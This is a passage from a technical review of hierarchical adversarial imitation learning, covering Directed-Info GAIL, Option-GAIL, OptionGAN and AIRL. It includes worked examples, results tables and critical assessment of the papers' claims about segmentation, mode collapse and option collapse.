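The objective needs plausible code sequences, and the recordings contain none. Sharma and colleagues obtain them by fitting a variational autoencoder to the demonstrations before any adversarial training. Its encoder takes the current state and the previous code and outputs a probability for each value of the new code. Its decoder takes the state and a sampled code and predicts the demonstrator's action. The loss is:

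L_VAE = −Σ_t E[log π(a_t | s_t, c_t)] + Σ_t KL( q(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ_1:t) ‖ p(c_t | c_1:t−1) )

The first sum penalises poor predictions of the action. The second keeps the encoder's distribution over codes close to a prior. A code lowers the total penalty only if it reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

Sampling a discrete code normally blocks training, because a small change in the encoder's weights either leaves the sampled value unchanged or makes it jump. The Gumbel-softmax trick avoids this by adding random noise to the codes' log-probabilities, dividing by a temperature and applying a softmax. The output is a blend of the possible codes that changes smoothly with the weights. If two codes have noisy scores of 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives a blend of 0.55 and 0.45, while a temperature of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1 and 0. Sharma and colleagues lower the temperature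 from 5 towards 0.1 during training, so the codes become nearly discrete.

They then freeze the encoder and train the low-level policy as follows.

1. Run the encoder on the demonstrations to obtain sequences of codes.
2. Roll out the low-level policy in the simulator under these codes.
3. Train the discriminator to separate the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. It does not receive the codes.
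4. Update the low-level policy with the discriminator's reward plus λ₁ log q. The update rule is proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each change much as trust region policy optimisation does.

After training, the frozen encoder serves as the high-level policy and chooses each new code from the current state and the previous code.

The first stage alone therefore determines the segmentation, because the discriminator and the directed-information term act only on the low-level policy. That stage learns the modes by behaviour cloning with an extra input, so the segments are whichever ones help a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, predict the next action.

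The frozen encoder also has to choose codes in states it never saw in training whenever the policy leaves the demonstrated paths. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* blames the separate training stages for Directed-Info GAIL scoring below plain GAIL in a retest, and Jing and colleagues update both levels together. *ELMO* (2026), a robotics paper outside adversarial imitation, makes the same complaint. It divides robot recordings into segments of varying length and trains the planner and the action decoder jointly, without a separate first stage. It succeeded in 38.6% of trials on a new block-handling benchmark, compared with less than 5% for every baseline. However, its decoder also receives the robot's current observation, so joint training may not account for the whole gain.

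*LUCID* (2026) still trains in separate stages. It first trains a humanoid robot's low-level controller adversarially, with a skill code that changes from one phase of the task to the next, then freezes this controller and trains the high-level one. An oracle supplies the code for each phase during low-level training, so the method doesn't have to discover the phases.

### The link to expectation-maximisation

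An older way to learn options from recordings treats the options as missing data. Expectation-maximisation uses the current policies to compute each option's probability at each moment of a demonstration, refits the policies with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. A 2016 method by Daniel and colleagues does this with separate variables for the option and for whether it has just stopped. Sharma and colleagues merge the two into a single code. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports a simplification of this kind, since it derives an equivalent algorithm without the stopping variable.

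With the merged code, and leaving out terms that do not depend on the policies, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ_t Σ_c p(c_t−1, c_t | τ) log p(c_t | s_t, c_t−1) + Σ_t Σ_c p(c_t | τ) log π(a_t | s_t, c_t)

The first sum has the same form as the directed-information bound if each code depends only on the current state and the previous code. This sum averages over the demonstrations, whereas Directed-Info GAIL averages over the policy's own rollouts. The second sum is behaviour cloning with codes, which Directed-Info GAIL replaces with the adversarial loss. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their method as the adversarial counterpart of option learning by expectation-maximisation.

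They also call the autoencoder stage "exactly equivalent" to this objective except for the method of inference. This overstates the match, because the probabilities p(c_t|τ) use the whole recording, including the action at step t and everything after it, and the encoder receives neither. In the motorway example, the driver turned the wheel before the car visibly moved, so expectation-maximisation could place the switch at the first frame with a turned wheel. Until the car's position began to change, the encoder could at best switch with the right frequency.

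### Circle-World

Circle-World tests whether a code can resolve an ambiguity that no policy based only on the current state could. An agent starts at the origin of a plane, draws a full circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise. The circles vary in radius. The state is only the agent's position and the action is a direction of motion, so the agent takes two opposite actions at every point on the path. Their average is zero, so a least-squares policy would output no direction.

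The encoder also cannot infer from position alone which pass it is on, so it has to use the previous code to keep track of the direction. Sharma and colleagues allowed two code values and expected one for each direction, but the autoencoder divided the path into semicircles.

Semicircles are a good solution because the code only has to differ between the two passes at each point of the circle. For example, if the code switches at the start and at the opposite point, one code can mean "move away from the start" and the other "return to it". The agent leaves along one side and comes back along the other, then makes the same trip in reverse. Position and code together determine the action at every point, so the autoencoder can predict the demonstrator's actions as well as it could with one code per direction.

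To get whole circles, Sharma and colleagues added a penalty on switching to the autoencoder's loss:

L_s = Σ_t [ 1 − (c_t−1 · c_t) / max(‖c_t−1‖, ‖c_t‖) ]

For a discrete code, written as a vector with a single 1, each term is 0 if the code stays the same and 1 if it changes. The leave-and-return solution switches codes three times per demonstration, and the clockwise-anticlockwise solution switches once. With the penalty, the two codes matched the two directions.

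The preference for whole circles came from the researchers. They describe the penalty as a prior that moves solutions towards "human notion of sub-tasks", and here it also matched how they had built the task. But a demonstrator who thought in terms of leaving and returning would have produced the same recordings, and the penalty would have led to the wrong segmentation. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because both descriptions fit all of them. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as asking the demonstrator or interrupting the task halfway round to see what happens next.

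A preference for few switches is also wrong for some tasks. A walking robot changes phase several times a second, and a strong penalty on switching would merge the phases of a stride into one code.

Sharma and colleagues then replaced the learned high-level policy with one that used the codes in the opposite order. The agent drew the anticlockwise circle first and the clockwise one second, an order that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the low-level policy follows the code, because a policy that had memorised the usual order would have failed. However, the new behaviour was easy to produce, since the demonstrations already showed both directions at every point and the researchers supplied the order, which was the only new part.

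### Rooms, strides and returns

The Four Rooms maze has the opposite difficulty, since its demonstrator had no sub-tasks for the method to find. The maze is a 15 by 11 grid with four rooms joined by corridors. The agent starts in a random cell and has to reach an apple in one of the rooms. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues generated the demonstrations with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, as they explain in *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Unsegmented Demonstrations using Causal Information*, an earlier workshop paper on the same method.

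With four code values, one code took the agent from each upper room to the diagonally opposite lower room, and another did the reverse. A third took it from the top-right and bottom-left rooms to the horizontal corridor. The high-level policy switched between codes on the way to the apple. Sharma and colleagues call these meaningful navigation strategies, and a person can easily describe them. But the demonstrator was a shortest-path algorithm, which computes a route to a destination without using strategies, so there is no true segmentation to compare the codes with. The codes compactly summarize the routes. They also do not correspond to the four possible destinations, which are the closest thing to modes in this demonstrator.

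On the simulated hopper and walker, the codes changed roughly periodically and matched phases such as jumping, flight and landing. When Sharma and colleagues plotted the recorded states in two or three dimensions, different codes occupied different regions. Raising the number of code values from four to eight on the hopper gave similar phases, which suggests the result does not depend heavily on that choice. On a swinging pendulum, one code covered fast motion, another slow motion near the target position, and a third everything else.

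In all of these robot tasks, the current state largely determines the code. The low-level policy receives that state, which already distinguishes flight from landing, so a code that repeats the information adds little. The codes therefore give a readable description of a stride, but the robots may not need them to walk. Circle-World is different because the state does not include the direction of travel.

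The returns fit this interpretation. Sharma and colleagues used 25 demonstrations for each pendulum task and 50 for the hopper and the walker, and averaged the return over 300 episodes:

| Task | GAIL | Autoencoder alone | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −121.4 | −142.9 | −125.4 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000.0 | 218.8 | 1,000.0 |
| Hopper | 3,623.4 | 499.1 | 3,662.1 |
| Walker | 4,858.0 | 1,549.5 | 5,083.9 |

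Directed-Info GAIL and plain GAIL are close on every task. The largest difference is 226 points, on the walker, where the standard deviation across episodes is 302 for GAIL and 356 for Directed-Info GAIL. Over 300 episodes, that difference is enough to conclude that one trained policy was better than the other. But the reported standard deviations cover episodes, not repeated training runs, so they don't show whether the same method would do better if both were retrained.

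The autoencoder did far worse than both. Its decoder had learned the codes and could predict the demonstrator's actions, but its errors compounded when it controlled the robot. On the hopper, adversarial training with the encoder frozen raised the return from 499 to 3,662.

### A correct segmentation and a failed grasp

The Fetch task shows even more clearly that a model can segment a task correctly without learning to perform it. A simulated robot arm has to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, with both locations chosen at random in each episode. Given 500 demonstrations, Directed-Info GAIL correctly divided them into picking and placing. But the robot still could not do the task, because it reached the object and then repeatedly failed to grasp it. Plain GAIL failed in the same way.

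These findings are consistent because the encoder had fitted its segments to the recordings before the robot moved. The encoder needs only a rough cue to recognise a recorded grasp, such as where the gripper is relative to the object, but the robot has to close the gripper at the right moment and in the right place to perform one.

Sharma and colleagues then added direct supervision. At each training step they drew a batch of states from the demonstrations and penalised the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. They combined this gradient with the adversarial one. The average returns over 100 episodes were:

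| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | −14.07 |
| GAIL | −13.29 |
| GAIL with supervised loss | −12.05 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | −11.74 |
| Directed-Info GAIL with supervised loss | −9.47 |

The return is a poor guide to success on this task. Sharma and colleagues note that the reward penalises a correct grasp followed by a wrong movement more than a failed grasp. Unsupervised Directed-Info GAIL never completed the task but scored slightly higher than supervised GAIL. In their videos, supervised Directed-Info GAIL succeeded much more often than supervised GAIL, which often closed the gripper too early or not at all. They do not give a success rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

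Their explanation is that the arm's state is very similar just before and just after a grasp, although the right actions differ. A code for "pick" or "place" separates the two. If this is right, the code helped for the same reason as in Circle-World, by giving the policy information it could not easily get from the state. Even with a code for the right phase, the policy learned to grasp only when it was also trained with the demonstrator's actions as direct targets.

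### Do the autoencoder's codes prevent mode collapse?

Sharma and colleagues claim that conditioning GAIL on codes from the first stage "prevents the issue of mode collapse in GANs". The workshop paper makes the same claim with only Four Rooms as evidence. Neither paper measures how many of the demonstrated modes the policy reproduces, so the claim rests on an argument.

Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) had already made that argument in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* for codes that stay fixed during a trajectory. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every demonstration, so leaving out a behaviour increases its reconstruction error, whereas a GAIL policy can leave one out and still look realistic. If the autoencoder's code removes most of the ambiguity, the demonstrations that share a code contain roughly one behaviour, and GAIL no longer has to cover several modes for each code.

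In their method, unlike in Directed-Info GAIL, the discriminator also receives the code. It compares the policy's behaviour under a given code with the demonstrations that have that code, so a policy that does the same thing under every code gets a low reward under most of them. In Directed-Info GAIL, the discriminator gives a state-action pair the same score whatever the code. If the policy ignores its code but produces realistic pairs, only the λ₁ log q term can penalize it.

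That term is small, since Sharma and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.01 on the hopper and 0.001 on the walker. If the policy reaches a state where q gives the prescribed code a probability of 0.01, log q is −4.6, so the penalty is 0.046 on the hopper and 0.0046 on the walker. The discriminator's reward, −log D, is about 0.69 per step when it cannot distinguish the policy from the demonstrator. A policy can therefore ignore its codes with little loss of reward if this makes its behaviour slightly more realistic.

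The discriminator gives some protection against losing modes when every demonstration contains all of them. An agent that drew only clockwise circles would never produce the anticlockwise state-action pairs, and the reward for those pairs would rise. Directed-Info GAIL drew circles in both directions in Circle-World. But a code can protect only the variation it represents. The circles also differed in radius, and a two-valued code for direction doesn't stop the policy from drawing every circle the same size.

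Other combinations give the autoencoder more influence over the final policy. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes starting GAIL from the autoencoder's policy, or adding a penalty for moving away from it. The supervised loss in the Fetch experiment has a similar effect, because it increases with every demonstrated action the policy fails to reproduce.

Even giving the discriminator the code does not guarantee coverage. Vahabpour and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' approach on a robot arm whose demonstrator reached for targets spread evenly through a cube. The positions the trained arm reached had an entropy of 0.85 nats, compared with 2.18 for the demonstrator, a drop equivalent to spreading evenly over only about a quarter of the volume. When the policy was given the code of a particular demonstration, it hit that demonstration's target only 18.6%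 of the time. Vahabpour and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Their test also used a continuous code that stayed fixed throughout each trajectory, so it does not measure Directed-Info GAIL, but it does contradict the general claim that codes from an autoencoder are enough to prevent mode collapse.

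## Option-GAIL: matching the options as well as the actions

Directed-Info GAIL fixes its segmentation before adversarial training starts, and its discriminator never receives the codes. Option-GAIL (Jing et al., 2021) revises the segmentation throughout training and gives its discriminator the options along with the states and actions.

A toy environment with one state and two actions, left and right, shows why the discriminator needs the options. Suppose a "steady" agent has one option that always goes left and another that always goes right. It keeps its current option with probability 0.99 at each step, so it goes the same way for about 100 steps at a time. A "restless" agent has the same two options but picks one at random at every step. If both agents choose their first option by a fair coin toss, each is equally likely to go left or right at any step, so their state-action occupancy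 measures are identical.

A "one-option" agent never uses its second option, and its first goes left or right with equal probability. It has the same state-action occupancy measure as the steady and restless agents. It also produces the same trajectories as the restless agent, so those two can't be told apart from recordings. The steady agent's long runs are visible in a recording, but a discriminator that receives one state-action pair at a time can't detect them.

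### One-step options and their occupancy measure

Jing and colleagues use the option model from the background section, with a high-level policy π_H and a low-level policy π_L. They call it the one-step option model because the agent chooses an option at every step, even if it nearly always keeps the current one. At the first step, a placeholder serves as the previous option. The probability of stopping option o′ in state s is 1 − π_H(o′|s,o′).

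The option-occupancy measure counts how often, discounted over time, each combination of state, action, option and previous option occurs:

ρ(s,a,o,o′) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a, o_t = o, o_t−1 = o′} ]

This measure separates the three agents. If we leave out the first step and scale the total to 1, the steady agent has 0.495 on "left after left", 0.495 on "right after right" and 0.005 on each of the two switches. The restless agent has 0.25 on all four. The one-option agent has the full 1 on its single option following itself.

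Jing and colleagues prove that only one pair of policies can produce a given option-occupancy measure. The pair follows from the measure by division:

π_H(o|s,o′) = Σ_a ρ(s,a,o,o′) / Σ_a,o ρ(s,a,o,o′)

π_L(a|s,o) = Σ_o′ ρ(s,a,o,o′) / Σ_a,o′ ρ(s,a,o,o′)

For the steady agent, the first formula gives a probability of 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005), or 0.99, of keeping the left option. The proof combines the state and the previous option into one enlarged state, and the action and the new option into one enlarged action. This turns a hierarchical policy into an ordinary policy, so the one-to-one link between ordinary policies and occupancy measures applies to it too. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extended the theorem to teams whose members each observe only part of the situation.

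Option-GAIL minimises the divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's option-occupancy measures. This divergence is never smaller than the one between their state-action measures, so reducing it to zero also matches the actions. The objective is GAIL's, with a discriminator that takes four inputs:

min over π_H and π_L, max over D of { E_π[log D(s,a,o,o′)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a,o,o′))] − λH(π) }

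Option-GAIL has no separate information term because the discriminator receives the options. Suppose the labelled recordings contain a change from "follow" to "overtake" only when the next lane is clear. A policy that makes this change while the lane is full immediately receives a low reward, even if the car has not yet begun to steer.

### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between inferring the demonstrator's options and training on the result, in the style of expectation-maximisation. One round runs as follows.

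1. Roll out the current policy in the simulator and store the state, action, option and previous option at each step.
2. Label each demonstration with the most probable sequence of options under the current policy.
3. Train the discriminator to separate the policy's steps from the labelled demonstrations.
4. Update both policies with the reward −log D(s,a,o,o′).

The last step splits into two ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The low-level policy's state includes the current option. The high-level policy's state includes the previous option, and its action is the new option. Jing and colleagues alternate between them, using proximal policy optimisation for each problem.

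Because the labels are based on the whole recording, they can mark a switch at the moment the driver turns the wheel, which Directed-Info GAIL's encoder could not do. The trained policy doesn't need the later frames because it chooses its options with π_H.

### A three-step Viterbi example

The labelling step uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable hidden sequence behind a series of observations. Let α_t(o) be the log-probability of the best sequence of options that ends in option o at step t. Then:

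α_t(o) = log π_L(a_t|s_t,o) + max over o′ of { α_t−1(o′) + log π_H(o|s_t,o′) }

The algorithm computes α step by step, stores the best previous option each time, and traces the sequence back from the best final option. With T steps and K options, this takes about T × K² operations. Jing and colleagues found that it took 0.16% of the training time with two options and 0.07% with six.

Suppose a recording has three steps, and options A and B are equally likely at the start. The three recorded actions have probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 under A, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 under B. The learner's high-level policy keeps its current option with probability 0.8. Using products instead of sums of logarithms, the calculation is:

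- **Step 1:** A has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and B has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- **Step 2:** The best way to reach A is to stay in A, which gives 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.216. The best way to reach B is to switch from A, which gives 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.036.
- **Step 3:** Staying in A gives 0.216 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0173. Switching from A to B gives 0.216 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0346.

The best path is therefore A, A, B. If the learner keeps its option with probability 0.95 instead, the same recording gets a different segmentation:

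| Path | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.0173 | **0.0244** |
| A, A, B | **0.0346** | 0.0103 |
| A, B, B | 0.0230 | 0.0068 |
| B, B, B | 0.0102 | 0.0144 |
| Other four paths together | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

The third action fits B eight times better than A in both cases. A learner that rarely switches still infers A and treats the action as unusual, while one that switches more often infers a switch to B. The inferred option changes from B to A when persistence rises above about 0.89. The inferred options therefore depend partly on how often the learner itself switches, and the learner then trains on them.

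### What the guarantees cover

The uniqueness theorem applies to a known option-occupancy measure, but the demonstrator's is unknown. Option-GAIL replaces it with a hybrid that combines the demonstrator's states and actions with options inferred by the learner. If the learner's high-level policy never leaves option A, the Viterbi algorithm labels every recorded step A. The options are then the same in the rollouts and the demonstrations, and Option-GAIL reduces to GAIL. The one-option agent would therefore count as a perfect match for the steady agent's recordings, although it never holds a direction for long.

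Seo and Unhelkar note that without labels or rules for the subtasks, several solutions can fit the demonstrations, even if the learner uses all its options. Their methods therefore accept labels for some of the demonstrations.

Jing and colleagues also prove that the divergence never increases from one round to the next if two conditions hold. First, the algorithm must sample option sequences from the posterior, which means drawing each sequence according to its probability given the recording. Second, each policy update must reduce the divergence, which noisy adversarial training cannot guarantee. Even if both conditions hold, the divergence can level off above zero.

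The proof also differs from the algorithm in using the probability of the options given a single state-action pair, whereas the algorithm infers the options from the whole recording. Suppose that, in the toy environment, the learner is the restless agent and the recordings come from the steady agent. Given only a single step to the left, the restless agent's previous option is equally likely to be either one. Labelling the recordings with these probabilities reproduces the restless agent's own option-occupancy measure, so the divergence is already zero and minimizing it would not change the learner.

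In the whole recording, in contrast, nearly every step to the left follows another, so the Viterbi algorithm labels the previous option "left" as well, and the divergence is positive. The learner can therefore learn to hold its options for longer. Option-GAIL can resolve the ambiguity between the steady and restless agents in this way, although the convergence proof does not describe it.

Hierarchical behaviour cloning fits both policies directly to the recordings. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) proves that an algorithm of this kind converges with high probability to a region around the true parameters. The proof requires some regularity conditions and a demonstrator whose policy fits a version of the option model. Recordings alone can't establish whether a human driver meets that last requirement.

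### Using only the best path

Option-GAIL uses only the most probable option sequence for each demonstration, although the convergence theorem requires sampling from the posterior. Jing and colleagues say that this saves computation and that training still converged in their experiments.

The best path can have less than half of the total probability. With persistence 0.8, the best path is A, A, B, which has only 39% of the total across all eight paths. With persistence 0.95, the best path labels the third step A, even though the paths that end in B have a combined probability of 56%.

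These errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose the learner starts with persistence 0.95 and adjusts it to match how often the labels stay the same. The best path, A, A, A, contains no switches, so the learner's persistence would rise to 1, and it could not infer a switch in any later round. Averaging over all the paths would instead lower the persistence to 0.84. A real dataset has many more steps, and a discriminator adjusts the policy less directly, but best-path labels still favour long segments whenever the learner rarely switches.

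In hidden Markov models, this shortcut is called Viterbi training. Lember and Koloydenko (2008), in *The adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models*, show that it is biased. Even with unlimited data, it generally moves away from the true parameters when started there, whereas ordinary expectation-maximisation does not.

The bias may sometimes help by removing unnecessary parameters. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2013), in *Comparative Analysis of Viterbi Training and Maximum Likelihood Estimation for HMMs*, solved a model in which a continuous range of parameters fits the data equally well. Viterbi training converged faster than maximum likelihood on this model and set to zero the parameters that the data could not determine. It was generally less accurate when the data did determine the parameters. Neither analysis involves a discriminator, so they only suggest how Option-GAIL's shortcut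 might behave.

### Four robot tasks

Jing and colleagues tested Option-GAIL on four simulated tasks, with four options in each:

- **Hopper:** a one-legged robot moves forward, with 1,000 time steps of demonstrations.
- **Walker:** a two-legged robot moves forward, with 5,000 time steps.
- **AntPush:** a four-legged robot pushes an obstacle aside and enters the room behind it, with 50,000 time steps.
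- **CloseMicrowave:** a robot arm reaches for a microwave door and closes it, with 1,000 time steps.

The most informative baseline uses the same kind of hierarchical policy but matches only states and actions. The returns were:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | AntPush | CloseMicrowave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,656 | 5,006 | 116.6 | 149.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 276 | 589 | 4.6 | 26.0 |
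| GAIL | 535 | 2,788 | 54.8 | 39.1 |
| Hierarchical cloning | 971 | 3,094 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Hierarchical policy, options not matched | 3,697 | 3,688 | 20.5 | 57.0 |
| Option-GAIL | 3,700 | 4,837 | 95.0 | 100.7 |

Matching the options raised the return on AntPush from 20.5 to 95.0 but made no real difference on the hopper. Without option matching, the hierarchical policy did worse on AntPush than plain GAIL, which has no hierarchy. On the walker, the gain was about 1,150 points, but the baseline's results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 983).

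Hierarchical cloning scored 89.2 on AntPush, close to Option-GAIL's 95.0. Jing and colleagues suggest that cloning needs a lot of data and had enough on this task. This explanation fits Option-GAIL's larger leads on the other tasks, which had at most a tenth as many recorded steps.

The scores for methods that train in the simulator are optimistic, because they use the highest average return that each run reached during training. A user without access to the true reward would not know when to stop training. Jing and colleagues evaluated the cloning methods after a fixed 100 passes through the data, so those methods did not have this advantage.

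In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) reran Option-GAIL on the same AntPush recordings and obtained 98.9, close to the original result. But plain behaviour cloning scored 90.2 in their tests, compared with 4.6 in the original. They used a larger network and a different training schedule, so the original cloning baseline was probably poorly trained. IQ-Learn, a non-adversarial method without options, scored 116.6, the same as the demonstrator, so a robot can learn AntPush fully from these recordings without any hierarchy.

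*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* retested Option-GAIL and also found that it did better than GAIL on the hopper, the walker and a version of AntPush, although its returns fluctuated during training. The results support matching the options when the learner already uses GAIL with a hierarchical policy, but they are much weaker evidence that these tasks need a hierarchy.

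### Removing one part at a time

Jing and colleagues also removed individual parts of Option-GAIL on the walker, and each change lowered the return.

When the demonstrations had random option labels instead of inferred ones, the high-level policy kept the same option throughout. The gain therefore depends on the labels being related to the behaviour, not merely on having several low-level policies.

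Another test removed the previous option from the discriminator's inputs. The discriminator could then detect how often each option occurred in each state, but not how long it lasted or which option came before it. In the toy environment, the steady and restless agents would become indistinguishable again.

The largest reported drop came from pretraining the high-level policy by hierarchical cloning and then freezing it. This reduced the walker's return from 4,837 to 892 and the hopper's from 3,700 to 437. The return fell to about zero on AntPush but was 74.3 on CloseMicrowave, still well above GAIL's 39.1.

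Jing and colleagues present the frozen version as a stand-in for Directed-Info GAIL, but the comparison puts that method at a disadvantage. Directed-Info GAIL did far better on the hopper and the walker in Sharma and colleagues' tests, which used 50 demonstrations for each robot. Jing and colleagues' hopper test used only 1,000 time steps of data, about one full-length episode. With so little data, a cloned high-level policy is likely to choose poorly in unfamiliar states, and freezing it prevents later training from correcting it. The ablation shows that joint training helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that two-stage training always fails.

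Jing and colleagues also plotted the options over time. With Option-GAIL, the options inferred from the walker's demonstrations switched in the same pattern as those the policy used in its own rollouts, whereas the two patterns conflicted without option matching. Since the learner's policy produced both sets of options, the agreement shows that the policy can carry out its own segmentation of the demonstrations, which might still differ from the demonstrator's.

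Jing and colleagues trained the AntPush demonstrator with the double actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that itself uses options. They could therefore have tested Option-GAIL more strictly by comparing the options it inferred with the demonstrator's true options, but they did not. Seo and Unhelkar did compare inferred intents with known ones on other tasks, and Option-GAIL was sometimes no better than chance.

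### Does the hierarchy collapse into one policy?

*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* argues that Option-GAIL "may degenerate into a poorly-performed monolithic policy", especially without option labels, because nothing in the objective ties the choice of option to the behaviour that follows. To fix this, the paper proposes a directed-information term, which the next section covers.

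Option collapse is a common problem in reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes cases where learned options last only a single step and others where one option runs for entire episodes. One explanation is that an agent can solve any Markov decision process with ordinary actions alone, so it has no reward incentive to maintain a hierarchy. There is no general solution yet. Imitation learning has a similar weakness, because a single policy can reproduce the behavior of a demonstrator whose actions depend only on the current state.

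The main evidence on the other side is a test on the hopper in which Jing and colleagues allowed between two and six options. Training went equally well with three or more options, and exactly three stayed active, but it converged less well with two. They conclude that Option-GAIL automatically deactivates redundant options, so the user doesn't need to choose the number precisely.

This result rules out a collapse to one option on the hopper. A small entropy bonus on the high-level policy, which rewards varied choices of option, may have helped. Options can also collapse by all behaving alike, which counting the active ones does not detect. But the result was worse with two options, which suggests that the third was useful, and Jing and colleagues' plots show different options in different regions of the hopper's states and actions. However, an option that only marks a region of the state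 may add little, as with Directed-Info GAIL's codes for the same robot.

The model's use of three options also doesn't mean that the demonstrator had three modes. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy produced the hopper's demonstrations, so there were no true options to recover. The other options may have gone unused because the task has three useful phases, or because best-path labelling favours simpler models, as it did in Allahverdyan and Galstyan's example. Sampling the labels from the posterior instead, with everything else unchanged, would help distinguish between these explanations.

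The claim that Option-GAIL collapses is therefore plausible but unproven in general. The one-option agent shows that the objective permits collapse, and the policy trained with random labels shows that the high-level policy can settle on one option in practice. But the retest behind the claim reports returns, not how many options stayed active or how much they differed. Low returns could also result from unstable training or poorly learned skills.

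Seo and Unhelkar raise a related doubt about a version of Option-GAIL they adapted to teams. They gave it the true subtask labels for 20% of the demonstrations, then plotted the agents' paths with the subtask held fixed. The options did not collapse into one in this test, but the paths were noisy and did not head for any particular goal. They say it is hard to tell whether the method learned a real hierarchy or only a good joint policy over actions and options.

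More recent work addresses the ambiguity by using extra information about the demonstrations. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOKI, which learns from recordings alone, without a discriminator. LOKI uses a label for each recording's overall task to find rough boundaries between skills, refines them, and then trains the skills with an explicit stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates on a simulated kitchen benchmark and skills that people can interpret. But LOKI also forces all demonstrations of a task to share the same sequence of skills. On the motorway, every drive to the same exit would have the same sequence of following and overtaking, however many slow cars the driver met.

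## OptionGAN and H-AIRL: learning a reward for each option

Option-GAIL's discriminator takes the option as an input, so steering out can earn one reward under "follow" and another under "overtake". As with any GAIL discriminator, however, its output becomes constant once the policy matches the labelled demonstrations. OptionGAN gives each option its own reward, and H-AIRL changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward function remains after training.

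### OptionGAN: a gate that uses only the state

*OptionGAN* builds both the policy and the reward as mixtures of experts, in which a gate weights the outputs of several smaller models. With π_O(o|s) for the gate's weight on option o, the two mixtures are:

π(a|s) = Σ_o π_O(o|s) π_o(a|s)

R(s) = Σ_o π_O(o|s) r_o(s)

Each r_o is a discriminator that takes only states as input, so the method does not need the demonstrator's actions. In each round, the learner collects rollouts, trains the gate and the discriminators together, and then trains the low-level policies on the combined reward. The gate therefore learns to divide the states in whatever way helps distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, and this division need not follow the demonstrator's changes of behaviour.

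OptionGAN's loss pushes the gate towards picking a single expert because it averages the experts' squared errors, rather than taking the squared error of their average. Suppose the right answer is 1 and two experts output 0.6 and 1.2, with weights of one third and two thirds. Their weighted average is 1, so the squared error of the average would be zero and neither expert would improve. OptionGAN's loss is 0.08, and moving all the weight to the second expert lowers it to 0.04. In 40 training runs, every gate weight in a million samples ended up within 0.1 of either 0 or 1.

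With a gate this decisive, the state alone determines the option. Every option stops after each step, and the previous option has no influence on the next. The motorway driver is in the same state for all hundred steps, so the gate treats them alike and the policy cannot keep the wheel turned for ten steps in a row. The policy would also fail on Circle-World, because the right direction at each point depends on which circle the agent is drawing. On the simulated hopper, the options did persist for a while, with one covering the landing and another the end of take-off, but this is because the option depends on the hopper's state, which changes gradually.

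The number of options in use depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalize uneven use. With a penalty weight of 10, four options accounted for 27%, 21%, 25% and 25% of use. With a weight of 0.01, two accounted for 62% and 38%, and the others were unused.

### Learning from demonstrators under different gravity

OptionGAN's main test is what its paper calls one-shot transfer. Demonstrators learned to run under 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times the Earth's gravity, and each supplied ten trajectories. The learner then trained in normal gravity, for which it had no demonstrations. The baseline had one reward and one policy. Average returns over ten runs were:

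| Robot | Demonstrators | Baseline | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,658 | 2,775 | 3,409 | 3,464 |
| Cheetah | 4,157 | 1,296 | 1,679 | 2,219 |
| Walker | 4,218 | 3,230 | 3,925 | 3,769 |

All these gains are more than twice their standard error, except the cheetah's gain with two options. When the demonstrations came from normal gravity, options still helped the cheetah (3,715 with two options against 3,213 without) but made little difference to the hopper or the walker. On a harder task, in which a humanoid runs to a moving target, the score was 2,114 with four options and 1,455 without, but the standard errors are too large to show whether options helped.

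The paper presents reward options for handling demonstrations that arise from different reward functions. In the gravity test, though, all four demonstrators had the same goal and only the physics differed. The gate sent much of the 0.75-gravity data to one option and much of the 1.25-gravity data to another, so the options separated the data by environment. Gravity also stays constant within a recording, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that switches partway through.

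It also does not show that the rewards are reusable. The learner kept training against the discriminators in the new environment, whereas a reusable reward would have to work after the reward's own training had finished. The baseline divided neither the reward nor the policy into options, so the gain could come from dividing the policy alone.

### A discriminator that contains a reward

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

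D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

Here D is high for the demonstrator's state-action pairs, the opposite of the GAIL convention above. Training D fits only f, because π is already known. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Summed over a trajectory, this is the maximum-entropy objective with f as the reward.

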